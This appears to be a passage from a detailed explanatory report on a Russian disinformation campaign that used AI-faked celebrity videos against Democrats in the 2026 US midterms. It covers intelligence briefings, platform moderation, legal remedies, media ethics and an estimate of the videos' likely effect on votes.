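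Russia's other aim was to make Americans distrust the election itself. Himes gave "don't trust your voting machines" as an example of the message. He said the Russians wanted to "generate a sense of chaos and anarchy" (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). The known celebrity scripts serve the first aim much better. They tell viewers that Democrats are criminals, and none of the published descriptions mentions rigged voting machines.

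#### The use of AI

The report says Moscow is using AI tools to spread disinformation, according to Meduza's summary of Politico's article. That finding would apply equally to the celebrity videos and to Storm-1516's clips, AI-written articles and fake photographs. Reuters' account mentions AI only where Warner refers to fake advertisements that the press had already reported.

#### Ukraine as a motive

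Matishak reports that Warner and Himes suggested Russia was using American support for Ukraine as a wedge issue, as it had in the 2022 midterms. A wedge issue is one that divides a party's own voters. Meduza adds that the lawmakers thought Russia could target supporters of Ukraine in both parties. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also lists Democrats and supporters of Ukraine separately.

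In October 2024 a US intelligence official had described a similar motive, telling reporters that Moscow wanted to erode support for congressional candidates who favoured helping Ukraine, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024). The official wouldn't name the candidates, but the Associated Press thought they were likely to be Democrats and centrist Republicans.

The celebrity videos only partly fit the motive of helping Russia in the war. They mention Zelensky, but they tell viewers to reject all Democrats, whatever their views on Ukraine, and they don't target pro-Ukrainian Republicans. If helping Russia in the war was the purpose, the operators had apparently decided that a Republican Congress would be better for Moscow overall.

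The lawmakers were less definite about the Kremlin's own role. Matishak writes that both "hedged at how explicit the Kremlin's actions have been", so their remarks don't settle whether the Russian government gave direct orders, worked through contractors or tolerated people trying to please it.

#### China, Iran and North Korea

Warner said China had been more selective than Russia, often concentrating on local races or smaller issues and sometimes working through Chinese nationals. He said Iran had been "more anti-Trump" but was probably more interested in disruption in Europe. Matishak includes North Korea among the countries making influence efforts but gives no details.

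Accounts of the evidence about China differ. Matishak writes that the assessment found China was again making targeted efforts. Reuters quotes Himes as saying only that there was "no reason to believe" China had stopped, which could be an assumption based on past elections.

#### No sign of tampering with votes

Himes drew a "profound distinction" between influence campaigns and interference with voter rolls or machines. "We are not seeing either the capability or the intent to interfere," he told reporters. He also said that "we have never seen an operation to actually interfere", which is true only if "interfere" means changing votes or disrupting the count. US prosecutors accused Russian military intelligence officers of stealing the data of about 500,000 voters from a state election board in 2016, but investigators found no evidence that Russia changed any votes.

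The October finding on vote tampering matched what House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) had reported nearly four months earlier. Their letter of 2 July to the acting Director of National Intelligence cited testimony that there was no credible information of foreign intent or capability to affect election infrastructure.

### Did US intelligence blame Russia for the celebrity videos?

Neither Warner nor Himes is known to have mentioned the celebrity videos. Himes told reporters that the pair couldn't give details of the misinformation because the material was classified. NPR, Reuters and The Record quote no remark by either of them about celebrities, fake CNN clips or Matryoshka, and Meduza's summary of the Politico article doesn't attribute one to them.

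Warner named two targets of fake videos, Talarico and Jon Ossoff, who he said "in particular are being dinged" by advertisements made with AI. He had just received a classified briefing, but he was citing news reports when he named them. Members of Congress often cite published reports so they can discuss sensitive subjects without confirming anything secret.

It isn't clear which videos Warner meant. Matryoshka had smeared both candidates, and Shalev reports that some of the celebrity clips also mentioned them. The Storm-1516 video about Talarico had appeared the day before. "Fake advertisements" could describe any of these, but it fits the Storm-1516 video least well because it posed as a victim's personal testimony.

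Meduza's headline connected the celebrity videos to the officials' statements, although the officials had not done so. The article reports the lawmakers' statements first and mentions the videos further down, as a finding by Antibot4Navalny. Someone who read only the headline would therefore see a claim that the article doesn't make.

The classified report may well discuss the celebrity videos. They had been online for about six weeks, MS NOW and Bloomberg had covered them, and they would be an obvious example of Russian AI disinformation against Democrats. Because the lawmakers haven't mentioned the videos, the public can't use the report as evidence about who made them, but the lawmakers' silence isn't evidence that the report leaves them out.

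An official attribution identifies particular material and says who was responsible for it, as US agencies did in October 2024 with the allegations against Tim Walz. Warner and Himes described a general pattern of Russian activity, which makes it more plausible that Russia was behind the celebrity videos but doesn't confirm it.

Himes said the House committee would receive another briefing the following week, arranged by its Republican chairman, Rick Crawford. Warner planned to push for a similar closed session in the Senate. Members of both parties could question officials about the same intelligence at these sessions.

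### Does it matter that both lawmakers are Democrats?

The top Democrats on the intelligence committees had a political interest in the subject. A story about Russia attacking Democrats two weeks before an election could win their party sympathy. They had also openly criticized the administration's handling of election intelligence. In a January letter, they demanded that Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, explain why she attended an FBI search of an election office in Georgia, according to *Top Intelligence Committee Democrats Demand Answers on Gabbard’s Presence in Fulton County* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. They also accused her in the letter of trying to dismantle the teams that counter foreign threats to elections.

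But the report the lawmakers described came from the administration's intelligence office, and Clayton is a Trump appointee. It would be strange for that office to invent a Russian campaign that favoured the president's party. Crawford and other Republicans with access to the same intelligence could have contradicted the lawmakers if they had exaggerated what they read.

Warner and Himes also made statements that a partisan trying to frighten voters might have left out. They called the Russian effort familiar and said that other countries were active too. Himes said there was no sign that any foreign power could change the results.

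The assurance about voting machines also served the two lawmakers' interests, though in a different way. Both expected Trump to contest a defeat, perhaps by claiming that foreign hackers had altered the count, and they wanted to discredit such a claim in advance. If Trump announced an Iranian operation on election day, Himes planned to go on television and say that the Gang of Eight had received no such information. The testimony cited in July makes the assurance more credible, although that testimony also reached the public through Democrats.

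The administration had taken a different position in March, when Gabbard said that US intelligence had identified no foreign threat to the elections, as Zengerle, Chiacu and Landay (2026) reported in *Top US spy says no foreign threats to November elections*. Warner pointed out at the time that the annual threat assessment had left out foreign election meddling for the first time since 2017. Gabbard's statement and the October report don't necessarily contradict each other, because the celebrity campaign hadn't started in March. But Russia had targeted several American elections in a row, so it was always hard to believe that there was no threat.

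The government may also have become less able to detect such campaigns. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes how the administration dismantled centres that had tracked foreign disinformation. With fewer analysts, the government could produce fewer findings about individual videos, even if the videos are Russian.

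White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis told NPR that "extreme Democrats and the media" were dismissing concerns about voter fraud and that Trump was protecting elections. Her statement responded to the lawmakers' prediction that Trump would reject the results, but she did not mention the Russian campaign.

### Greenfield's doubts and Russia's denials

Daniel Greenfield is the clearest sceptic about the videos themselves, suggesting that a teenager could just as easily have made them. That suggestion overlooks the accounts that posted them. In the column *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate*, Greenfield also argues that Democrats and friendly journalists were looking for a new version of "Russiagate", a dismissive name for the allegations that Trump's 2016 campaign worked with Russia.

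That might explain why MS NOW was interested in such obscure posts, but not why Antibot4Navalny flagged them. The group tracks pro-Russian bots wherever they appear. It had already been following the same network's attacks on European politicians and exposing fakes about the German chancellor, Merz, who is a conservative, so helping the Democrats seems an unlikely motive.

Greenfield could make a better argument by pointing out that the link to Russia depends heavily on Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group whose full evidence about the accounts is not public. A mistake is possible, and so is a hoax by someone who wanted Russia blamed. Graphika's report makes a simple mistake less likely. A hoaxer would have needed to take over Matryoshka's accounts, or build convincing imitations, for videos that hardly anyone watched.

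Russia's denials are less useful because none is known to concern these videos. The Stochastic Parrot lists an article from the Russian state news agency TASS containing a Kremlin denial, but the article dates from 17 July, about seven weeks before the first celebrity clips. The site found no Russian response to the Matryoshka allegations in the 18 reports it compared on 16 October. On 21 October, Reuters asked the Russian embassy about the lawmakers' statements and got no immediate reply. Reuters noted that Moscow had denied meddling in past US elections. Dougan's denial of links to the Russian government concerns Storm-1516.

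A specific denial from Moscow would be weak evidence, because a government would deny the operation whether or not it was responsible. Moscow could offer more persuasive evidence, for example by identifying and prosecuting people in Russia who ran the accounts without permission.

Reporters remained cautious even about fakes with stronger evidence of a Russian link. On 28 October, a week after the lawmakers spoke, an Associated Press article on MPR News described the videos accusing two Democratic Senate candidates of sexual assault as "likely from Russia". Researchers had traced those videos to Storm-1516, the operation with the better-documented connection to Russian intelligence. "Likely from Russia" also reasonably describes the first 16 celebrity videos. For the later ones, "possibly" may be safer until someone connects the accounts that posted them to the network.

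## How did X, CNN, the celebrities and the government respond?

X suspended about 80% of the accounts in Matryoshka's American operation, but new ones kept appearing, and nobody has reported how quickly the company acted. The only known response from an impersonated performer came from Eric Braeden's publicist. CNN doesn't seem to have commented publicly. No federal agency is known to have publicly identified the celebrity videos as Russian, although agencies publicly identified other fakes as Russian in 2024. The performers and CNN may have had legal claims, but no realistic way to pursue them against anonymous people who are probably in Russia.

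### How much of the network did X remove?

The 80% figure comes from 黃, who retells a report in *The Sydney Morning Herald* and doesn't say who calculated it. It covers the whole operation, including accounts that posted only candidate smears. If researchers calculated it, they could count only the accounts they had found, so the true share may be lower.

Researchers also told reporters that new accounts kept replacing the suspended ones, which makes 80% less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the operators open ten accounts a day for 40 days, and X suspends each one after eight days. By day 40, X has suspended 320 of the 400 accounts, exactly 80%. But 80 accounts are still active, the same number as on day 10. (These numbers are invented. Nobody has published the real ones.)

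How fast X removes the posts matters more than the share it eventually removes. The view counts that Antibot4Navalny tracked stopped rising after about an hour, so a post has already had most of its views by the time X suspends the account the next day. A late suspension still stops the account from posting again and breaks any link the operators have sent to newsrooms. X may sometimes have been slow to act. Lead Stories linked to the 22 September post about Fred Durst and two other musicians in an article published six days later, so the post may still have been online.

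Meduza, NPR and 黃 don't quote any comment from X about the network, so it is unclear which rule the company applied to the accounts or whether it agrees that they are Russian. Before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it published archives of posts from accounts it had removed and linked to foreign states. A similar archive of the Matryoshka accounts would let outsiders check the attribution.

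The same network also posted on Bluesky in September, according to *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), the Ukrainian outlet NV's summary of a *New York Times* report. But the videos described in the summary attacked Senate candidates.

### Did the videos break X's rules?

X's rules, as published in 2025, prohibit manipulated media that may deceive people and lead to harm. The company considers whether the material has been significantly altered, whether the user presents it deceptively, and whether it is likely to cause widespread confusion or other serious harm. A clip with a cloned voice and a stolen CNN logo meets the first two tests, but the third is harder to apply to a video that hardly anyone watched.

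X's ban on platform manipulation fits better. It prohibits using multiple or automated accounts to make content look more popular than it is. Inflating a post's view count with bots would break this rule even if the video were genuine, so X can enforce it without deciding whether a voice is real. The rule applies equally to clips that only added false captions to genuine footage.

X also shows users some information about where an account is based. The profile that first posted the Storm-1516 videos about James Talarico listed its location as the United States, but NPR reports that X had flagged the account as possibly using a proxy, which can hide a user's real location. Users could see that warning if they opened the profile, but most people who come across a video in their feed never do.

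### How quickly did X act on the Storm-1516 videos?

X's response to the Storm-1516 videos is better documented. The two Talarico videos went up on Tuesday 20 October, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared one of them. Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views for one video within 24 hours, according to NPR. By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the three that shared the video. The other two had taken down their posts, though NPR doesn't say whether X made them.

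X also took less than two days to remove the first post of the Sherrod Brown video and suspend the user. But MPR News reported that copies of both videos were still online on 27 October.

X may have responded to the celebrity videos at a different speed than to the Talarico video, which drew complaints from a Senate campaign and immediate attention from several research groups. The celebrity posts had few viewers to report them.

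### What did CNN and the other news organisations say?

The Insider, Meduza and NPR quote no statement from CNN about the use of its logo. MS NOW, as quoted by Greenfield, called the logos "unauthorized", but its reporter could have written that without hearing from CNN. CNN may have complained to X privately, since businesses often report trademark misuse through a platform's complaint form without announcing it.

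*The New York Times* reported on the network on 18 September, focusing on the attacks on Senate candidates. According to NV's summary, the article also said some of the fakes imitated CNN, the BBC and *The New York Times* itself, which warned readers that the newspaper's name was being misused. On the same day, Matryoshka-style clips of Braeden, Alyssa Milano and others appeared under the newspaper's logo.

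### Did any of the celebrities respond?

Braeden's publicist told Lead Stories that the claim in his video was false. The Insider, Meduza and NPR quote no response from the other 18 named performers or their representatives, and don't say whether reporters asked for one. A performer could have posted a denial on social media that the articles don't mention.

Indifference is only one possible explanation for the lack of published responses from the performers. Some may never have heard of the videos. Others may have asked lawyers or agents to get the clips removed, or decided that a denial would bring more attention to a post with a few dozen interactions. A statement from Julia Roberts, for example, would almost certainly have reached more people than the fake video of her did.

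The people whose identities Storm-1516 used had less reason to stay silent, because the fakes made them look like the source of a sexual assault accusation. Zyon Lewis and Haya Akbik spoke to reporters, and their denials helped expose the videos. Akbik also told the Associated Press that Congress should regulate "AI slop on the internet". Talarico's spokesperson, JT Ennis, accused "the most powerful people in the world" of slandering the candidate with deepfakes and foreign bots.

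### What did federal agencies do?

US officials knew about the Russian campaign by September. Classified assessments had concluded that the Kremlin had authorised a new online influence campaign, according to NV's summary of a report in *The New York Times*. Officials told the newspaper that it seemed smaller and less coordinated than some earlier ones. But the public learned this from the newspaper, and then in October from two opposition lawmakers, Mark Warner and Jim Himes. According to Landay, they had asked the Director of National Intelligence for the briefing they described.

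The agencies had been much more open in 2024. On 25 October that year, the intelligence director's office, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems, jointly blamed Russia for a video that seemed to show someone tearing up ballots for Trump in Pennsylvania. The video had begun to spread only the day before. In October 2026, CISA didn't answer the Associated Press's questions about the Storm-1516 videos. The White House and the intelligence director's office didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about the lawmakers' statements. The agencies may have been investigating privately, but that wouldn't have warned voters.

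By then, the administration had cut most of the teams that specialised in foreign influence.

| Team | Its work | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign influence and shared leads with technology companies | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February |
| CISA's election disinformation staff | Helped officials respond to false claims about voting | CISA put staff on leave in February and stopped the work |
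| State Department office against foreign information manipulation | Tracked and exposed foreign propaganda, mainly abroad | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the intelligence director's office | Brought together intelligence on foreign influence, including threats to elections | Tulsi Gabbard announced in August that she would cut it back and move its core work elsewhere |

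The administration said that work of this kind had led to censorship of Americans. Republicans had long complained that federal officials encouraged social networks to remove lawful posts. The Supreme Court considered a case about such contacts in 2024 but decided that the plaintiffs had no standing, so it didn't rule on whether the officials had broken the law.

The cuts mainly affected the staff who turned findings into warnings for platforms, local officials and voters. The intelligence agencies could still collect information about Russia, as the classified reports show. The FBI could still investigate crimes, and CISA still existed.

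Even with those teams in place, the government might not have commented on the celebrity videos. In 2024 the agencies publicly identified only a few fakes, typically ones that had spread widely or undermined trust in the vote. The FBI disowned two fake videos that November, but both used the FBI's name. The agencies might not have thought a clip of Melora Hardin with a few dozen interactions was worth a public statement.

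An executive order that Trump signed in 2018 requires the director of national intelligence to assess foreign interference within 45 days after a federal election. If the order is still in force, the assessment is due by 18 December 2026. The order's definition of interference includes deceptive attempts to influence voters, so it could cover the celebrity videos. The assessment doesn't have to be made public.

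### Could the celebrities or CNN sue?

#### Rights in a name, face and voice

Most US states recognize a right of publicity, which gives people some control over the use of their identity and can cover their voice. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford, whose advertising agency had hired someone to imitate her voice in a car commercial.

That case involved selling cars, and the right is strongest against advertisers. California's main statute covers the unauthorised use of a person's name, voice or likeness on products or in advertising. It exempts uses in connection with news, public affairs or "any political campaign". The makers of the celebrity videos weren't selling anything, and their message was political. A lawyer could argue that the exemption shouldn't cover a foreign forgery, but the case would be difficult.

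Tennessee's law fits better. Since July 2024 it has protected people against unauthorised use of their voice, real or simulated, and it isn't limited to advertising. But few of the performers have an obvious connection to Tennessee.

#### Defamation

A performer suing for defamation would have to show that a false statement of fact had damaged their reputation. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that whoever made the statement knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Malice would be unusually easy to prove here, because whoever clones a person's voice knows the person never said the words.

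Damage to reputation is harder to show. Falsely reporting that an actor has stopped supporting the Democrats may be embarrassing without being defamatory. A performer would have a better case over a clip in which they seem to call innocent people paedophiles. Some states also allow "false light" claims over highly offensive falsehoods, even if they don't damage someone's reputation.

The Democrats attacked in the clips would face other obstacles. The slogan "All Democrats Are Criminals" refers to too many people for any one of them to sue over it. Roy Cooper would have a stronger claim, because one clip attributed an invented statement to him. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that a fabricated quotation can be defamatory if it materially changes what someone said.

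#### The CNN logo and the original footage

Trademark law protects CNN against uses of its logo that confuse the public about where something comes from, which is what the logo was meant to do in these clips. But the law mainly covers the sale, distribution or advertising of goods and services, and courts disagree about how far it applies to political speech.

Copyright may be the quickest way to get a clip removed. The videos reuse footage from Cameo and television interviews, and whoever owns that footage can send X a takedown notice. X has a strong incentive to act promptly because it could otherwise lose its legal protection against copyright claims. Whoever posted the clip can object, but has to give a name and address and accept the authority of a US court, which Matryoshka's operators would be unlikely to do. A notice removes only the posts it identifies, so the owner would have to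 find every new copy.

#### Suing X instead

X is easier to find than the operators, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from lawsuits over what users post. Intellectual property claims are an exception, though federal appeals courts disagree about whether they include claims under a state's right of publicity. The court covering Pennsylvania has ruled that they do, and the court covering California has ruled that they don't. Even where a claim is possible, the performer would have to show that X itself was responsible for the misuse.

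### Do laws on election deepfakes help?

By 2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in elections. Most cover only deepfakes of candidates, so they would apply to a fake video of Talarico but not to one of Sarah Jessica Parker talking about him. Some are broader. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to create and publish a deepfake video of any real person with the intent to influence an election, but only within 30 days of the vote. For the 2026 midterms, that period began on 4 October, and the clips that researchers and fact-checkers have dated all appeared in September.

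California required large platforms to block or label certain election deepfakes. X joined a challenge to that law, opposing a legal duty to remove manipulated media that it can ban under its own rules. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down the law because it conflicted with Section 230. The judge also struck down another California law, which restricted people from distributing such deepfakes, on free speech grounds.

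The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the US a federal right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness. Members of both parties reintroduced it in Congress in April 2025. A performer could notify a platform of an unauthorised copy, and the platform would have to remove it promptly or risk paying damages. The bill doesn't seem to have become law by the election. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

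The NO FAKES Act would have helped the performers more than most existing laws, because they could have used it without identifying the operators. But it covers digitally generated copies of a person, so it probably wouldn't apply to real footage with a false caption, such as the Jamie Lee Curtis clip.

In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law doesn't cover political deepfakes.

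### Why are the operators so hard to reach?

A performer who wanted to sue would first have to find out who posted the clip. A court can order X to hand over an account's email address, phone number and connection records, but these may not identify that person. The operators seem to use hijacked and purchased accounts, so the registered owner could be a victim or a seller, and a proxy can hide the operator's real location.

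If the records identified someone in Moscow, the performer couldn't serve legal papers through the usual treaty channel, because Russia has refused since 2003 to deliver them for American civil cases. A US court might allow the performer to email them instead. If the defendant didn't respond, the performer would probably win by default. But Russian courts would be very unlikely to enforce the judgment, and the defendant may have no property in the United States to seize.

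Proving that the Russian state was responsible could make a civil case even harder, because foreign governments have broad immunity in US courts. One exception covers some injuries that happen in the United States, but not defamation or deceit. In 2019 a federal judge dismissed the Democratic National Committee's claims against Russia over the 2016 hacking of the committee's computers because Russia had immunity.

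Prosecutors have had little more success. In 2018 the Justice Department charged 13 Russians and three organisations over attempts to influence the 2016 election. One of the organisations was the Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-linked group that PolitiFact says had infiltrated social media platforms. None of the 13 has stood trial, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Charges can still make travel risky for the accused, and they put evidence on the public record. Nobody outside government has been able to publish such evidence about Matryoshka's leadership.

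Americans who knowingly help a foreign operation are easier to prosecute. NPR reports that one of the large accounts that shared the Talarico video had advertised for paid partnerships on X, but it does not report that anyone paid the account to share the video. No American is known to have helped spread the celebrity videos.

### Should journalists have publicised the videos?

Greenfield complained about coverage of posts with "dozens of interactions", and it is fair to ask whether to publicise such fakes at all. Disinformation researchers have argued about this for years. The operators regularly tag newsrooms, which suggests that they want coverage.

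Whitney Phillips argued for restraint in *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), a guide for journalists covering extremists and online manipulators. Phillips advised reporters to consider whether a story had already spread beyond the community where it started, because coverage could otherwise give it a wider audience. The celebrity videos had not spread that far by 12 September. Greenfield's own column shows how coverage can help a slogan spread. Greenfield quoted MS NOW's description of the videos, including the #AllDemocratsAreCriminals hashtag, and a user then reposted an excerpt of the column on Free Republic, a conservative forum whose readers might well like the slogan.

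Repetition can also make a false claim seem more believable. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found in 2018 that people who had seen a fake headline once rated it as more accurate when they saw it again, even with a warning that fact-checkers disputed it. The effect was small, but it is a reason not to repeat an accusation in a headline.

The main argument for early publicity is that people can recognise a trick more easily if they already know about it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in 2022 with short videos that explained common methods of manipulation. Viewers became better at recognising those methods, but only by about five percentage points when the videos ran as YouTube advertisements. A warning that Russian operators are putting false words into real Cameo footage could work the same way without repeating the fake videos' claims about Democrats.

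Publicity can also help the people who are impersonated, since a performer can't deny a video they have never heard of. Antibot4Navalny could have warned X, CNN and the performers' agents privately. That would have avoided giving the videos an audience, but it would have depended on each of them acting. Voters would also have heard nothing, because the agencies that warned voters in 2024 had stopped doing so.

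Fear of exposure doesn't seem to have deterred the operators. Shalev argues that the fake clips of Brandy Zadrozny show they "expect to get caught and have decided it doesn't matter". If that is right, publicity is useful only to the extent that it helps viewers and the people impersonated.

Journalists could also report on the videos without fully publicizing them, as The Insider did by withholding its links. In October, NPR reported on the Storm-1516 videos without naming Talarico or saying what they accused him of. The Associated Press named Talarico and Brown but left out the accusation. Meduza gave both. NPR's approach does the least to spread the smear, but it is less useful to a Texas voter who has just seen the video and wants to know whether it is true.

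A warning about the celebrity videos would have been almost useless without the performers' names. The accusations against Democrats were easier to leave out, and so was the hashtag, which gave readers a way to find the clips. MS NOW told its audience that the campaign hadn't gone viral. That was probably the most important fact to include, because without it a warning about a Russian operation could make a few barely watched posts sound like a major threat to the election.

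## Could the videos have changed votes?

The celebrity videos may have changed a few votes, but they almost certainly didn't change the result of any Senate race. Higham (2026) reported in *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* that Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. Roy Cooper, Jon Ossoff and James Talarico, the three candidates the clips reportedly mentioned, all won by at least 12 percentage points.

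Their victories don't prove that the clips had no effect, because each might have won by slightly more without the videos. Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly, which would require knowing who saw a clip and how they would otherwise have voted.

A Democrat loses a vote because of a clip only if a real voter sees it, believes it and changes their mind because of it. The lost vote affects the result only if the race is close. Some evidence exists about each step, though most comes from other videos and elections.

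### Did likely Democratic voters see the clips?

Each post probably reached a few thousand real people, and nobody knows how many of them were American voters. Even among voters, a clip couldn't take a vote away from a Democrat if the viewer was already planning to vote Republican.

The best study of this question concerns the 2016 presidential election. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Americans and linked their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter (now X) feeds. They looked for posts by accounts run by Russian influence operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency.

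1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts. People who called themselves strong Republicans were exposed to roughly nine times as many of the posts as Democrats and independents were. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or voting.

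The study covered only one platform and couldn't show whether anyone had read a particular post. It also wasn't an experiment, so it could have missed a small effect. But the Russian accounts of 2016 had a better chance of persuading people than Matryoshka's did. Many had spent years posing as Americans and had built real followings, while Matryoshka relies on disposable accounts and bots.

If the audience in 2026 also leaned Republican, most viewers of the fake Julia Roberts clip would not have voted for Democrats anyway. Nobody has published data on who those viewers were.

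### Would they have believed what they saw?

In a 2025 *Journal of Politics* study, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether about 5,750 Americans would believe political deepfakes. Up to half of the participants found fabricated videos of politicians credible, but equivalent false stories in text or audio were just as credible.

Those figures probably overstate how many people would believe a clip on X. Participants in an experiment have agreed to watch the video, while someone scrolling may see only a second or two of it. The celebrity clips also came from unknown accounts, and some viewers would wonder why no one else was reporting news as big as De Niro turning against the Democrats.

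Barari and colleagues found that brief warnings sometimes reduced the effect of deepfakes, but only somewhat. In three experiments published in *Communications Psychology* in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed a total of 673 participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most participants still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even if they had been warned beforehand that the video was fake. This was true even of participants who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky couldn't rule out that the way they framed the task had influenced the answers.

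Labels on AI-written text had a similarly weak effect in a study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025). AI-generated messages about public policies moved the views of about 1,600 Americans by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written the message made no significant difference. This finding is less relevant to the celebrity videos, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, while a fake endorsement has little value once viewers know that the celebrity never gave it.

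### Can a celebrity change someone's vote?

The most impressive evidence that celebrities can influence votes comes from Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama in the 2008 Democratic primary. Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore compared counties where Winfrey's magazine and the books she recommended sold well with counties where they didn't. They estimated that the endorsement brought Obama about a million votes.

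Endorsements are unusually likely to matter in a primary, though, because the candidates belong to the same party and often agree on policy, so voters have less basis for choosing between them. Winfrey also had an enormous and loyal audience, and her endorsement of Obama was real, with public appearances alongside him. In a general election, most people already prefer one party. When ABC News and Ipsos asked Americans in September 2024 about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, 81% said it made no difference to their vote, 13% said it made them less likely to vote for Harris, and 6% said more likely. People aren't very good at judging what influences them, but these answers give little reason to expect large effects from a fake video of Melora Hardin.

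One promising idea behind the clips was to show people who seemed to be turning against their own side. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found in 2011 that newspaper endorsements influenced readers more when they were surprising, for example when a left-leaning paper backed a Republican. An attack on Democrats from a famous liberal, under the CNN logo, could be persuasive for the same reason, but the surprise also makes it harder to believe.

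Even professional political advertising has small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. On average, watching one changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points.

Such effects also fade quickly. During the 2006 race for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with Rick Perry's campaign to randomise when and where its television advertisements ran. The advertisements shifted voters' preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within a week or so. The clips that researchers and fact-checkers have dated all appeared in September, more than six weeks before election day. Some states had started early voting by then, but most viewers would have had time to forget what they saw.

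### How many votes could the clips have moved?

A rough calculation can show how large the effect might have been at most. It uses deliberately generous assumptions:

- The ten documented posts each reached 5,000 real people, with no overlap, which makes 50,000 viewers.
- All 50,000 were American voters who had planned to vote for a Democrat.
- The clips changed the minds of 5% of them, about seven times the average effect of the professional advertisements.
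- Everyone who changed their mind voted Republican instead of staying at home, so each of them moved the margin by two votes.

On these assumptions, 2,500 people switched sides, which moved the margins by a total of 5,000 votes nationwide. The effect on any one race depends on where those people lived.

Because the videos attacked Democrats, the closest Senate race that a Democrat lost is a better test of whether they changed a result than the closest race overall. That race was in Louisiana, where the unofficial counts in The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary* put the Republican Julia Letlow ahead by 25,797 votes. The closest race overall was in Mississippi, where the Democrat Scott Colom beat Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith. Higham gives Colom's lead as 5,611 votes on 12 November, and later counting widened it to about 8,000.

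| Race | Result for the Democrat | Votes lost from the margin if viewers were spread evenly by population | Votes lost if every viewer lived there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, Senate | Won by 5,611 (partial count) | About 43 | 5,000 |
| Louisiana, Senate | Lost by 25,797 | About 68 | 5,000 |
| Arkansas, 2nd House district | Lost by 4,423 | About 11 | 5,000 |

Louisiana has about 1.35% of the US population, so about 676 of the 50,000 viewers would live there. If 5% of them switched, the margin would move by 68 votes, or about a quarter of 1% of what the Democrat needed. Even if all 676 switched, the margin would move by only about 1,350 votes.

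The estimate of 5,000 viewers per post is uncertain. Suppose instead that each of the ten posts had 200,000 views, the highest figure anyone reported, and that every view came from a different real voter. With the other assumptions unchanged, the videos would have moved the margin in Louisiana by about 2,700 votes, a tenth of what was needed to change the result. To decide the race, they would have had to reach about 19 million real people nationwide. Undiscovered posts or copies on Telegram could not plausibly make up that difference.

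House races are harder to rule out because fewer people vote in each one. Democrats lost several districts, including the Arkansas district around Little Rock, by 4,400 to 6,400 votes in the unofficial counts, and other districts may have been closer. The clips could have decided the Arkansas race only if nearly all of the 50,000 viewers lived there, which is not plausible. If the viewers were spread evenly across districts, the clips could have changed the result only where a Democrat lost by fewer than about a dozen votes. Margins that small occasionally happen, as in 2020, when six votes decided a House race in Iowa. But Democrats won the House, so another seat would only have enlarged their majority.

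### The case that the direct effect was negligible

Greenfield mocked the campaign in September: "Really gonna tilt some midterms there." This was a guess based on the clips' low engagement, made before most of them had appeared, but the calculation supports it. Even if the clips had been ten times as persuasive as a professional advertisement, they reached too few people to affect the midterms.

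A video on X can make a difference when real people share it. Colom's campaign posted an advertisement there about Hyde-Smith's answer to a question about beef prices, in which she said there were "so many proteins to choose from". The advertisement went viral in mid-October and brought national attention to a race that forecasters had expected Hyde-Smith to win. Unlike the Matryoshka clips, it reached a large audience, though nobody can be sure that it decided the election.

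The celebrity videos could even have helped Democrats slightly. More people probably learned of them from news reports that Russia was trying to hurt the Democratic Party than saw them on X, and some may have become more eager to vote for the party. There is no evidence that this happened, but the calculation doesn't account for the possibility, which is another reason to treat the totals as an upper limit.

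### Did the operators have other aims?

The operators may not have expected to change many votes, and if so, the calculation doesn't measure whether they succeeded. NPR describes the broader Russian goal as deepening divisions and eroding confidence in democracy, and Gordon gives a similar account. These are outsiders' interpretations of the operators' motives, and they are hard to test because almost any fake video could be said to sow division. Some narrower aims are easier to check.

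#### To waste fact-checkers' time

The operators' repeated requests to fact-checkers are good evidence for this aim. The tactic may be more damaging now than when it began, because Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025, removing an important source of income for some organisations that examine such clips. But nobody has shown that the celebrity videos kept fact-checkers from more important work.

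#### To appear in the press

The operators' habit of tagging newsrooms supports this aim too, and they got coverage from MS NOW, Bloomberg and many others. It's less clear what they gained, since journalists reported that the videos were fake and that few people had watched them. That would be a poor result if the operators wanted to persuade voters, but a better one if they were paid to get attention.

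#### To impress paymasters

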